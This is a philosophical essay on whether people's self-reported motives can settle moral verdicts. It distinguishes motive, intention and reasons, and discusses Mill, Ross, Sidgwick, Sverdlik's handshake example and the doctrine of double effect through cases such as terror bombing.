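# Whether people's stated motives can settle the moral evaluation of their actions

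## What would it take for a stated motive to settle a moral question?

A motive is the desire or concern that ultimately explains why someone acted. People state their motives to explain themselves, often with others' judgment in mind, and writers in ethics, psychology and law disagree about how much weight to give these statements. For example, a donor who pays for a new ward at a children's hospital might tell a reporter at the opening that she did it to help the children. Her statement is a self-report, a claim about her own motive, and it may be insincere or mistaken.

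People who hear it may want to judge different things. They may ask whether the gift was morally permissible rather than wrong, or whether she deserves credit for it. Or they may be more interested in her than in the gift, and want to know what it shows about her character, meaning what she cares about and how she is likely to behave when no ward is at stake.

One of these verdicts can be favourable while another is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) retells an example from the philosopher Julia Markovits, in which someone rescues a child from a burning house only for the praise and reward that will follow. The rescuer does the right thing but earns no credit for it; in Kant's phrase, the act lacks moral worth. Credit also differs from reward. Telech, in *Praise*, mentions a man who returns a lost pet solely for the money. The owner owes him the money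 but need not think better of him. Likewise, a hospital might owe its donor a plaque if it promised her one, but that would not settle whether she deserves admiration.

People's ordinary judgments of character can also differ from their judgments of whether an act is permissible. In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) describe a 2011 study in which participants judged two chief executives, one who asked for a cash bonus and one who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness. Participants thought neither request was wrong, but they thought worse of the character of the executive who wanted the table.

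### Motives, intentions and reasons

The donor's answer, "to help the children", could describe either her intention or her motive. An intention is what someone aims to do or bring about in acting, whether as an end or as a means. The donor intends to fund a ward, and she intends that the ward treat sick children. Pendergraft's *Motive and Rightness*, a review of the philosopher Steven Sverdlik's 2011 book of the same name, reports that Sverdlik defines a motive as the ultimate desire that explains why someone acted at all, or why their action had some feature. If someone drinks coffee to be more alert, the wish to be alert explains the wish for coffee, so the wish to be alert is the motive.

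Suppose any of three people might have paid for the ward. One is concerned for the children, another wants a reputation for generosity, and the third wants the tax relief. All three intend to fund the ward. The donor who wants a reputation also intends the ward to work, since a ward that failed its patients would not help her reputation. If she says she gave in order to help the children, her statement is true of her intention but false of her motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* distinguishes an instrumental desire, which is for something as a means to something else, from an ultimate desire, which is for something as an end in itself. She does want the children to recover, but this desire is instrumental because their recovery is a means to her reputation.

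A person can also have a good motive and a bad intention. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), gives the case of a man who commits perjury to save the life of a parent or benefactor. Sidgwick used the word "intention" to include unwanted effects that a person foresees, and later arguments about harm depend on whether that is a mistake. The man intends the false testimony under either definition, because it is his chosen means.

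One way to separate motive from intention in law has been to treat motive as a further layer of intention. Guver (2024) explains in *The Unity of Motive* that the jurist John Salmond called the part of an intention that corresponds to the crime the "immediate intent". He called the part that goes beyond the crime, and supplies the reason for committing it, the "ulterior intent", and held that this is what lawyers mean by motive. His account works well for the donor who wants the tax relief, but less well for motives that do not point to any further goal. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, treats motive as the wider notion. Revenge responds to something that has already happened ("he killed my brother"), and saying that a man acted out of friendship interprets his act rather than adding a later stage to his plan. If the donor gave out of gratitude because the hospital treated her son years ago,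 she may want nothing beyond the ward itself, yet she plainly has a motive. The definition therefore has to mention concerns as well as desires.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone in fact acted. If a hospital has been turning sick children away because it lacks beds, that fact is a normative reason to pay for a new ward, even if nobody ever does. If a donor pays for the ward because of this, the fact is also her motivating reason. The two kinds of reason can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Lower child obesity would be a good reason for the tax, but it is not her motivating reason.

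On this usage, a motive is different from a motivating reason, which is the consideration a person acts on. Othello kills Desdemona out of jealousy, but his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, though she was in fact faithful. A person can therefore report her motivating reason truthfully without revealing her motive. Suppose the donor had told the reporter, "The hospital was turning children away." She could say that truthfully even if she wanted a reputation, because the shortage of beds is what will make her gift famous. Like the rescuer at the burning house, she would be responding to the right fact out of the wrong concern.

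### Self-interest, selfishness and altruism

Suppose instead that the donor says she did it for the tax relief. Many listeners would conclude too quickly that she was selfish. A self-interested motive is a desire for one's own good, which need not be unfair or harmful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a well-deserved nap that will not inconvenience anybody. Selfishness adds a disregard for other people's needs or claims. Whether the donor is selfish depends on what she was prepared to do to others to get the tax relief, which her stated motive does not show.

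An altruistic motive is a desire for another person's good for its own sake. Some writers use "altruism" more loosely for any behaviour that benefits others, so that a mother bear defending her cubs is altruistic whatever goes on in her mind. That looser sense can't distinguish between the donors' motives, because the ward will treat the same patients whichever donor paid for it. Nor does an altruistic motive guarantee a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry notes that people can be mistaken about what will do someone good. There may then be something admirable in their motive, even though they ought not to have acted as they did. For example, a devoted donor might insist on a ward that the hospital can staff only by taking nurses from sicker patients elsewhere.

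Altruism does not require sacrifice either. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket may ring the box office purely so that someone else can have the seat, and lose nothing by doing so. A single act can also have both altruistic and self-interested motives. A driver may slow down near a playground because she cares about the children and also because she does not want to be prosecuted. The first motive is altruistic and the second is self-interested. So it would be a mistake to infer from the donor's tax relief that she did not care about the children, or from her caring that the tax relief played no part.

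Some motives are neither altruistic nor self-interested. A person who returns a borrowed book on time because she promised to is acting on a moral motive, but she need not be thinking of the lender's welfare. The donor might likewise have given the money because she had pledged it. Malice, the desire to see someone harmed for its own sake, is also neither altruistic nor self-interested.

### Sincerity, accuracy and relevance

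Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the water, and who says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She then asks whether people can determine what their intentions are just by saying what they are. The same question arises about motives. The donor's statement settles a verdict on her only if it meets three conditions, each of which can fail on its own. She must be sincere, meaning that she says what she believes about her motive. Her belief must be accurate. And her motive must be relevant enough to decide the verdict, whatever else is true of the case.

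Sincerity is the easiest condition to picture. Suppose the donor knows she wants her name over the door but says she wants to help the children. If a wish to help them would be enough to earn her credit, her statement fails only because it is insincere. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) discusses a similar pretence from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man feigns concern for a wealthy relative's health in order to benefit from the will. Scanlon's point is that misleading people about one's motives can be wrong in itself. So the donor may not only fail to earn credit but also wrong the people she misleads. If the hospital's trustees gave her a seat on the board because they believed she was devoted to the patients, they have a complaint against her, however useful the ward turns out to be.

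An entirely honest person can still give an inaccurate account of her motive. The donor may believe she gave for the children's sake when she wanted them to recover only as a means to being admired, a wish she has never noticed. She may also make a less obvious mistake, because people often see two reasons for doing something and act on only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person could be aware of both reasons and moved by only one. In the same way, the donor might have truly cared about sick children for years, but signed because of the prospect of the opening ceremony. If she then said she gave out of concern for the children, she would be wrong, and examining her feelings would not correct the error, because she would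 find that she does care about them.

A donor may also mistake her own motive for a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) summarises the view, held by Nomy Arpaly and other philosophers, that a morally good person may respond to the right reasons without being able to say what they are. An embarrassed donor might tell the reporter, and believe, that she only wanted to keep the money from being taxed, when an afternoon she had spent on the old ward had moved her to give. Anyone who took her at her word would deny her credit that she had earned. Psychological egoism is the more extreme claim that every human act is ultimately done for the agent's own good. If that is true, no donor who reports an altruistic motive has ever been accurate, however sincere.

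The stated motive must also be relevant to the moral question. Suppose the donor says, sincerely and correctly, that she gave only because she wanted sick children to get better. If she took the money from her employees' pension fund, she still robbed them. So a true report of a good motive does not by itself establish that an act was permissible. John Stuart Mill went further and held that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. Sverdlik disagrees and thinks that a motive can sometimes make the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one. Even if Sverdlik is right, it does not follow that the motive alone decides the matter.

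A motive may be relevant to one verdict but insufficient for another, so the condition has to be checked for each one. For example, a single gift is limited evidence of a person's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose rule is never to do anything unless it is best for himself. He can still have altruistic motives, even on every occasion, provided that what helps others is also best for him. If the donor lives by that rule, she can truthfully say that she wanted to help the children. Most people would still hesitate to call her an altruistic person, since she would not have helped them if doing so had not also been best for her.

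When listeners cannot tell whether all of the conditions hold, the donor's statement may still be evidence. It can make a verdict more or less likely, but it does not settle the verdict, because there is still more to find out. How much the statement changes the likelihood depends on who else would have said the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the donor acted from concern or for her reputation. Nine in ten donors who acted from concern would say that they did it for the children, and so would eight in ten who acted for their reputation. Hearing her say it should then raise the listener's confidence in her concern from 50 per cent to about 53. Her statement is weak evidence because almost anyone would say the same at the opening of a children's ward.

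Once others know an agent's motive, they can also use it as evidence of what is likely to happen next. In Scanlon's account, as Lillehammer reports it, an agent's aims have "predictive significance". If the donor has also promised to pay the ward's running costs for ten years, but wants only publicity, the hospital has reason to worry that she will stop paying once the publicity ends. This would be true even if Mill were right that her motive could never make the gift itself wrong.

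## Can the motive make an act right or wrong?

Mill's claim that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action builds on the work of Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer and early utilitarian. Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce, and Bentham took happiness to consist of pleasure and freedom from pain. Bentham (1789) argued from this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that no kind of motive is bad in itself.

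Bentham thought people act because they expect the act to bring or prolong a pleasure, or to end or prevent a pain. A motive, for him, is this prospect of pleasure or pain acting on the will. He also held that pleasure, whatever its source, is the only thing good in itself, and that pain is the only thing bad in itself. Since people are always attracted by either a pleasure or an escape from pain, no kind of motive can be bad in itself. Even a spiteful man who expects to enjoy his neighbour's ruin is looking forward to a pleasure, and on this view the evil lies in the ruin. People can still call a motive good or bad because of its effects, but every kind of motive leads to good acts on some occasions and bad acts on others.

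Bentham supported this last step with a long list of examples. A boy who steals a cake and a boy who buys one both want the pleasure of eating it. Curiosity may lead a boy to read an improving book or to let a mad ox loose in a crowd. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, explains how Bentham accounted for this variety. People's circumstances differ, and a motive produces an act only together with beliefs, so a man who wants to please God will do whatever he believes God wants. Benevolence also varies in scope, and someone who cares only about his own family may treat outsiders badly for his family's sake.

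Bentham thought people overlook all this because their words for motives already contain a verdict. If a man ploughs a field for money, they call his motive industry, and if he kills for money, they call it lucre. In another of his examples, which is close to the hospital donor, a man gives a large sum to charity to win the public's good will. His enemies call his motive ostentation, while his friends call it charity or public spirit. So a listener who hears a flattering name for a motive needs to ask which desire the speaker means.

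Bentham's argument is weaker support for Mill than it may seem. Anyone who thinks that enjoying another person's pain is bad, even when the enjoyment does no further harm, will reject the premise that every pleasure is good. Bentham's examples also don't establish Mill's claim, because they keep the motive the same and change the act. They show that a motive alone cannot determine whether an act is right or wrong, but testing whether a motive ever makes a difference requires keeping the act the same and changing the motive.

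### The drowning man and the tyrant

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. A man who betrays a friend's trust is guilty of a crime, Mill adds, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more. To critics who complained that utilitarians expect everyone always to act for the general good, Mill replied that they had confused the rule for judging acts with the motive for doing them. In his view, people do ninety-nine in a hundred of their acts from motives other than duty, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as the acts themselves are permissible.

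Mill does not say exactly why the motive is irrelevant. Sverdlik tentatively suggests an argument on his behalf. For a utilitarian, only the consequences of an act can make it right. A motive is one of the causes of an act, so it cannot be one of its consequences. If two people each save a swimmer, and saving the swimmer has the best results in both cases, both acts are right, even if one of the rescuers hoped for a reward.

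The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a different rescue. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out only to inflict worse tortures on him. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right. Mill answered in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, the motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and the morality of the act depends entirely on the intention. The tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture, so his rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. He and the benevolent rescuer therefore perform different acts.

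This is a good reply, provided that Mill applies it to every rescuer. The man who hopes for payment also plans to do something beyond the rescue, which is to collect his money. Mill can say that observers should judge both him and the tyrant on everything they set out to do, and that rescuing someone and accepting a reward is not wrong. His answer is less clear if the tyrant relents as soon as his enemy is on deck. This tyrant has only saved a life, yet Mill's principle condemns the rescue because of what the tyrant had planned. Some people would say instead that the rescue was permissible and that the tyrant was wicked to plan the torture. That is a dispute about intentions, like the one over double effect, the doctrine that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong as an intended end or means.

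Davies had also asked about a man who betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend or someone close to him. Must a utilitarian call this a crime, just as if the man had acted from the meanest motive? Mill did not answer. Suppose the friend has left him a bottle of medicine to send to the friend's daughter, and the man discovers that it contains poison and pours it away.

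Mill could reply in the same way that a man who pours the bottle away to save the daughter has a different intention from one who does it for a bribe. But the man in Mill's own example also has a good aim, to help a friend to whom he owes more, and Mill still calls his betrayal a crime. A utilitarian does better to look at the consequences. Pouring away the poison is right because it saves the daughter's life. It would still be right if the man knew about the poison but acted only for a bribe, just as the rescue is right when the rescuer wants a reward. On this view, the betrayal in Mill's example would be wrong only if it did more harm than good. So a utilitarian can handle both of Davies's cases without giving any weight to motives, but the distinction between motive and intention really helps only in the tyrant case.

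### Can anyone have a duty to act from a motive?

The British philosopher W. D. Ross agreed with Mill about motives, although he was not a utilitarian and thought that people should sometimes keep a promise even when keeping it does no more good than breaking it. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross discusses a man who pays a debt solely to avoid a lawsuit. Unlike many people, Ross thinks that the man has done what he ought to do, because his duty was to pay, although paying from that motive has no moral worth.

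Ross's main argument is that people cannot summon motives at will. To act from love, as he understands it, someone must believe that an act would promote another person's welfare and must want to promote that welfare. Nobody can decide on the spot to have a belief or a desire. Ross thinks people have a duty to cultivate better motives over time, but they cannot "manufacture them at a moment's notice". A debtor who cares nothing for justice can pay today, but not from a love of justice. Since people have a duty to do only what they can do, his duty is simply to pay.

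Ross denies that a person who already has a good motive has a duty to act from it. He imagines someone who wishes to help one person and to injure another. In his view, this person ought to do the helpful act because they expect it to help, and acting from love is no part of the duty.

Ross's other argument concerns the sense of duty, which he considers the best motive. Suppose the debtor has a duty to pay from the sense of duty. Acting from the sense of duty means acting from the thought that something is one's duty, so the debtor must have some thought about what his duty is. If he thinks his duty is simply to pay, he is mistaken, because we have supposed that it is to pay from the sense of duty. If he thinks his duty is to pay from the sense of duty, we can ask what that second sense of duty is a sense of. The same problem returns however often he corrects the thought, because it still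 ends with a duty simply to pay. Ross concludes that nobody can have a duty to act from the sense of duty. He adds that it would be strange if people had a duty to act from lesser motives but never from the best one.

Walschots (2022), in *Kant and the Duty to Act from Duty*, distinguishes Ross's regress from another that scholars of Kant discuss. If every duty came with a further duty to do it from duty, that further duty would come with yet another, and nobody could fulfil them all. Walschots argues that Kant rejected the idea of a duty to act from duty, and that its main problem is the assumption that people can choose their motives at will. That problem does seem more important, because it also applies to gratitude and love, which people are equally unable to summon, while both regresses concern only the sense of duty.

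Not everyone who agrees with Ross's conclusion accepts his argument. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, argues that intentions do not in themselves affect whether an act is permissible, but thinks the argument that people cannot choose their intentions is flawed. Ross's argument also addresses only whether people can have a duty to act from a good motive. They might still have a duty not to act from a bad one, since someone who realises that he is writing a letter out of malice can stop writing.

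But stopping is not always an option. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick takes from Bentham the case of a man who, out of malice, prosecutes someone he believes to be guilty. Sidgwick thinks the prosecutor should try to get rid of his malice, but that if he cannot, and the prosecution is clearly his duty, it would be absurd to tell him to drop it. The prosecutor can refuse to insult the accused or take unfair advantage of him, because only malice prompts those acts. But when malice and duty prompt exactly the same act, Sidgwick says he himself is not conscious of any power to make one motive the cause and exclude the other.

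The contemporary philosopher Michael Slote takes the opposite view of this case. According to Van Zyl's *Accidental Rightness* (2009), Slote thinks the malicious prosecutor acts wrongly even though he does his duty, because an act's moral status derives from the agent's motives. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* raises a problem for views of this kind. In its example, a masochist can hurt some joggers or leave them alone, and his motive will be deplorable either way. If motives decided which acts are wrong, both options would be wrong, yet he obviously ought to leave the joggers alone.

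### Sidgwick against ranking motives

James Martineau, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, proposed judging acts by their motives in a way that does not require anyone to produce a motive at will. He held that when two motives conflict, the person should follow the higher one. His scale of motives, which Sidgwick reproduces, has thirteen levels, with censoriousness, vindictiveness and suspiciousness at the bottom, resentment in the middle, and compassion just below reverence at the top.

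Sidgwick doubts that thoughtful people could agree on how to rank motives. Some admire the love of fame, while others find it degrading to depend on popular favour. Even if everyone agreed, the ranking would be hard to apply because most acts have more than one motive. An injured man might feel pity for the person who injured him, and also a desire for revenge combined with a regard for justice. If pity ranks between revenge and justice, he cannot decide what to do from the ranking alone. He would also have to measure how much of each motive he had, and Sidgwick thinks people can identify their motives to some extent but cannot measure them.

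Sidgwick also denies that people should always act on the higher motive. Martineau describes a ship's captain who is caught in fog near a dangerous shore and is too lazy to slow down and take soundings. Martineau ranks fear above love of ease, so on his scale the captain should have acted on his fear. Sidgwick replies that we condemn the captain because he risked a disaster for a little comfort, and that we would judge differently if his fear were not also prudent. Martineau also ranks love of gain above love of ease, but a man who is overworking for money would do better to rest. And although compassion ranks well above resentment, courts might fail to punish serious crimes if judges always acted on pity.

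Sidgwick thinks that in a serious conflict people end up comparing the effects of their possible acts rather than the motives behind them. A critic who isn't a utilitarian may want to count promises and rights as well as effects, but this would not help Martineau, since these are also features of what a person does. Malice is the most promising candidate for a motive that is always bad, but Sidgwick points out that people accept even some forms of malice, such as righteous indignation. His examples count strongly against the idea that motives generally decide whether an act is right, though they leave open that a motive occasionally does.

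### Sverdlik's handshake

Sverdlik defends only this more modest claim, that at least one kind of act would be permissible from one motive and wrong from another because of the difference in motive. Pendergraft reports his main example, in which someone refuses to shake another person's hand. It is normally permissible to decline a handshake, but Sverdlik thinks it can be wrong to refuse out of racism.

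Sverdlik's explanation is consequentialist, meaning that he thinks the value of an act's consequences determines whether it is right. The argument he attributes to Mill also relies on consequences, but Sverdlik replies that a motive continues to guide how a person acts after the act begins. Someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while someone who kills out of greed will take it. People also care about why others treat them as they do. A man may not mind when someone with a cold refuses to shake his hand, but feel humiliated when a racist refuses.

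Sverdlik gives another numerical example. Two teenagers are each expected to visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her. The other dislikes the visits and goes only from a sense of duty, and although she tries to hide this, her grandmother can tell. The numbers in the table are units of happiness.

| Choice | Teenager | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The teenager who enjoys cards visits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
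| The teenager who enjoys cards stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| The dutiful teenager visits | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| The dutiful teenager stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

On these figures, a utilitarian should say that the first teenager does right by visiting and that the second does wrong. Sverdlik thinks she might do better to send a card. He thinks such cases are rare and mostly involve personal gestures like visits, kisses and favours, where other people care about the feeling behind the act. He agrees with Mill that saving someone from drowning is right whatever the motive.

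The disagreement with Mill is therefore smaller than it appears. In his footnote, Mill said only that a motive makes no difference to the morality of an act "when it makes no difference in the act", so a motive may still matter when it changes how someone does something. Markoč distinguishes considerations that matter in their own right from those that matter only through their connection with something else. On Sverdlik's account, motives matter only in the second way, by affecting how much happiness or hurt an act causes.

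Sverdlik also has an answer to the problem of summoning motives. According to Pendergraft, he considers a person who has two motives available, meaning that she is aware of both desires and can let either guide her. She may act wrongly if she acts from one and permissibly if she acts from the other. She does not have to create a new motive, so Ross's argument does not apply to her. But if both motives would lead her to do the same thing, Sidgwick would deny that she can choose between them. Sverdlik's answer is therefore most convincing when the motives would lead her to act differently, because Sidgwick accepts that people have some control in those cases. The racist can more simply avoid acting wrongly by shaking the man's hand.

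### The hidden motive

Suppose that the racist hides his motive perfectly by saying that he has a cold. His refusal then has the same effects as if he really had a cold, so Sverdlik has to say that the racist motive does not make it wrong. The lie itself may still be wrong. Pendergraft reports that Sverdlik admits that this is a drawback. Pendergraft finds the result odd but not serious, because people rarely conceal a motive perfectly.

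The result seems more damaging than that. If concealing the racism would make the refusal permissible, then the open refusal was wrong because of the hurt it caused. But someone who really has a cold could cause the same hurt if the other person mistook him for a racist. If he could foresee this, an account based only on effects would require us to treat his refusal the same way as the racist's, which most people would not do. Similarly, in Pendergraft's own variation, a man refuses to shake someone's hand out of racism but is mistaken about the other person's race. Pendergraft thinks the refusal is still wrong because of the motive.

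A defender of Sverdlik could say that a secret racist strengthens his racism each time he acts on it, which makes him more likely to harm people later. That may often be true, but it would not apply to a man who died the same evening. Another option is to treat some motives as good or bad in themselves and count this in the value of the act. In Sverdlik's example, doing something has effects worth 10 and not doing it has effects worth 12. If the motive for doing it is worth 3 in itself, the total rises to 13 and doing it becomes the right choice. A racist motive could lower the total in the same way, whether or not anyone found out. But Sverdlik rejects this option. As Pendergraft explains, he thinks the function of a desire is to change the world, so any value belongs to the state of the world a person wants and not to the desire itself. If he keeps that view, he has to accept the result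 about the hidden racist.

Other philosophers think cases like the handshake do not show that motives affect permissibility. In *Motive and right action*, Van Zyl (2010) examines cases in which a change of motive alone seems to make a right act wrong, and argues that each has another explanation. Van Zyl's earlier paper suggests why people may disagree about such cases. Joe, a doctor, sees a man choking in a restaurant. He is irritated at first, but then saves the man to impress the other diners. Most people say Joe did the right thing, while others find this implausible. Van Zyl argues that the two groups use "right" in different senses, and that they have nothing left to disagree about once they separate the claim that Joe did what he was obliged to do from the claim that he deserves admiration for it. Van Zyl thinks much of the dispute between Slote and his opponents is verbal in the same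 way.

This is a convincing account of Joe, and it could also explain why some people say that the malicious prosecutor acts wrongly. It is less convincing about the racist, because it implies that his refusal was permissible and only showed what a bad person he was, whereas the man whose hand he refused would probably say that the racist had wronged him. A better alternative explanation is that an open racist, unlike a man with a cold, insults the person in front of him. Insulting people is wrong, so there is no need to count the motive separately. This resembles Mill's reply about the tyrant, and it has the same difficulty as Sverdlik's account when the racism is hidden, because then nobody is insulted.

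### Good motives for harm and bad motives for help

The two sides usually agree about someone who gives a good motive for a harmful act. In one of Bentham's examples, a man who pities an arsonist lies in court to save him. For Bentham and Mill, the man's compassion does not excuse the perjury, and Ross would say it affects only the moral worth of what he did. Sverdlik has no reason to disagree, because the false testimony threatens the town in the same way whatever the witness felt.

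Suppose a woman tells her brother that he drinks too much, and he is hurt. If she was worried about him, she probably spoke gently, and he may come to see that she meant well. If she wanted to humiliate him, she probably spoke in a way that hurt him more and made him less likely to listen. Sverdlik can say that her motive made the difference between a permissible remark and a wrong one, while Mill can say that she did a different thing in each case. If she later says she was worried about him, that is some evidence of how she spoke, but anyone who was in the room has better evidence.

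When someone admits to a bad motive for a helpful act, the act usually remains permissible. Mill and Sverdlik both think that a man who saves a swimmer for the reward does the right thing, so if he admits his motive, he loses only the credit. Personal gestures are less straightforward. If a teenager hides her boredom throughout a visit and then tells her grandmother that she only came because she had to, her remark causes the hurt, rather than her motive, and she could still have avoided it by keeping quiet.

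If Pendergraft is right that a racist motive makes a refusal wrong even when the refuser is mistaken about the other person's race, then a man who sincerely and accurately admits that he refused a handshake out of racism has told us enough to conclude that he acted wrongly. A statement of a good motive, however, could not establish that an act was permissible. The donor who robbed her employees' pension fund acted wrongly even if her concern for sick children was real.

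## Should people consult their own intentions to learn what they may do?

Mill answered the case of the tyrant by arguing that the morality of an act depends on the agent's intention, not the motive. The doctrine of double effect, which is stricter about intended harms than about foreseen side effects, also gives weight to intention, but in a narrower sense than Sidgwick's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers set four conditions for an act that has both a good effect and a bad one:

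1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

Because of the fourth condition, a good intention is never sufficient. A doctor who treated kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by saying she intended only to relieve the pain. Many versions also require people to minimize the harm. The traditional Catholic version forbids intending an innocent person's death, whatever good would come of it. Weaker versions require only a stronger justification for an intended harm than for a harmful side effect.

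The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) discusses a version in which both pilots are fighting a just war and drop the same bombs on a military facility beside a children's hospital. The bombs destroy both buildings, and the war is won. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber aims to kill the children so that the enemy will surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital. Both want to win the war, so they may have the same motive. But the terror bomber intends the deaths as a means, so the doctrine of double effect condemns his raid even if it permits the other.

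### Thomson's pilot and doctor

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. If the doctrine of double effect is correct, it seems his advisers should say that he may drop the bombs if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention" with which he would act. She thinks he should find out how much the factory matters and how many children are in the hospital.

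Thomson's explanation is that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent is at fault. Someone can do wrong without being at fault, and she thinks someone can also be at fault without doing wrong. Her example is Alfred, who wants to hasten his sick wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may give it to her, since she needs it to live. But the example does not isolate the effect of intention, because Alfred has a false belief as well as a bad intention. McMahan points out that the same puzzle would arise if Alfred loved his wife and reasonably believed the cure was poison.

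A later example of Thomson's, which Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, quotes at length, avoids this problem. A dying patient in terrible pain wants an injection that will relieve the pain but also kill him. The only available doctor hates him and would give it for revenge. Thomson thinks that she may go ahead, and that her malice only shows something bad about her. If her intention made the injection wrong, the patient would have to go on suffering because of a defect in his doctor. (Specialists in palliative care report that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly, so such cases are less common than the philosophical literature suggests.)

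Thomson also mentions a doctor who cannot tell whether she intends only to relieve the pain. Under the doctrine, it seems she should not inject until she understands herself better. Cavanaugh replies that a defender of the doctrine could let her proceed, because she knows she intends to relieve the pain, merely suspects that she also intends the death, and is the only doctor there. This reply is sensible, but it means that someone can have good enough grounds to act without being sure of all her intentions.

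### Deciding what to do and criticising how someone decided

Scanlon agrees with Thomson but wants to explain why intention so often seems to matter. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he compares three hospital cases. In Drug Shortage, a patient in Room A needs the hospital's whole supply of a medicine, which could instead cure five patients in Room B. Everyone agrees the doctors may give it to the five. In Transplant, the five need organs, and a man in Room A has come in for a check-up. The doctors could save the five by giving him a lethal injection and using his organs, but everyone agrees this would be wrong.

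Scanlon's third case, Drug/Transplant, shows that we cannot fully explain these judgments by saying that killing is worse than letting someone die. The patient in Room A again needs the medicine, which is available, and the five again need organs. If the doctors withhold the medicine, he will die and they can use his organs. This also seems wrong, even though the doctors withhold a medicine he needs in Drug Shortage too. According to the doctrine of double effect, the difference is that the doctors intend his death as a means in Drug/Transplant, while in Drug Shortage it is a side effect.

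Scanlon explains the difference by asking what could justify an exception to the doctors' duty to treat the patient. Other patients' need for the same medicine can justify one, but the usefulness of his organs cannot, because people have a special claim over their own bodies. Withholding the medicine in Drug/Transplant is therefore wrong because the doctors have a decisive reason to give it and no good enough reason not to. One test is a doctor in that case who withholds the medicine out of laziness and has never thought about the organs. She does not intend the patient's death, but she still acts wrongly.

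Scanlon thinks people miss this because they use moral principles in two ways. Someone deciding what to do uses a principle to find which considerations count for or against an act. A critic uses the same principle afterwards to assess how someone decided. Suppose a builder breaks a promise to a customer because another job pays more. A critic might say he was wrong to put profit before his word. But when the builder was deciding, the consideration against breaking the promise was the promise itself, not his profit motive. Likewise, a critic can fault the terror bomber for treating the children's deaths as a reason to bomb. But Scanlon thinks the raid is permissible only if the military target justifies it, whatever the pilot hopes to achieve.

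Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, objects that this does not rule out terror bombing. Scanlon says that deadly force in war must bring a military advantage, and that killing civilians to break public morale does not count as one. Cavanaugh thinks this is ad hoc, since commanders have often attacked civilians because they expected it to help them win. The complaint is fair, but Scanlon could extend his point about organs and say that civilians' lives are not a resource for ending wars. That would bring him close to the doctrine's ban on using harm as a means, though he would apply the ban to what can justify a raid rather than to what the pilot intends.

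### Which replies work?

McMahan has two replies to the argument about looking inward. One is that people who sincerely want to know whether they may do something have usually not yet formed an intention. If the pilot learns that the military target justifies the raid, he will probably fly in order to destroy that target, but before he learns this, he has no intention to find by looking inward. This explains why the advice sounds odd, without assuming that intention is irrelevant. Similarly, a woman who wonders whether she may tell her brother that the shops are shut should check the shops and not her own mind, even though whether she lies depends partly on what she believes and intends.

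His other reply concerns a pilot who has already decided to bomb for the sake of terror. This pilot may be asking whether he is permitted to drop the bombs *for that reason*, and McMahan answers that he is not. Thomson can agree that the children's deaths do not justify the raid, but still insist that the pilot may drop the bombs because destroying the facility does justify it. McMahan thinks the pilot ought instead to drop them to destroy the facility. Sidgwick's doubt about the malicious prosecutor seems to apply here, because both aims lead to the same flight. But a pilot has more control over his plans than over his feelings. He can resolve to call off the raid if the facility turns out to be empty, even if the hospital is full. If he would really keep that resolution, he has become a tactical bomber.

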